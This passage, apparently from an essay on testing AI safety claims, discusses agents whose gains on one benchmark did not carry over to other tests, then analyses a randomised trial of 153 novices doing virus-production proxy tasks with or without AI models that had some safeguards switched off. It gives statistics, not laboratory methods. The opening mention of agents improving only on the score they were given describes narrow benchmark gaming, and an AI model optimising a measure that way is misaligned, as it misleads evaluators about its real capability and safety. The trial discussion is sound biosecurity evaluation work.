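These results are consistent with the two rejected papers. Chen's agents had a score to improve and could learn within an hour whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The choice of score still mattered, because when Chen's agents improved their results on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A model that does well on all these tests could still behave badly in a situation none of them covers.

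### A safety claim tested on 153 novices

Some safety claims need to be tested on people, which takes much longer. One such claim is that AI systems could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Language models do well on written biology tests, but these don't show whether a beginner can do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

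The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

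The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than people expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were too high, and the forecasters were wrong about which group would do better. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Someone who had thought such a doubling 50% likely should lower that to about 40% after learning only that the result wasn't significant. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

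The trial ended in August 2025, but by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models that most participants had used. The result is weak evidence that those models were safe, and even weaker evidence that their successors are.

A repeat of the trial could get more information from each person by counting partial progress. In this trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took all the steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. But it suggests that AI helped people get further. Progress is still a surrogate measure, because someone can complete many of the steps without making a virus.
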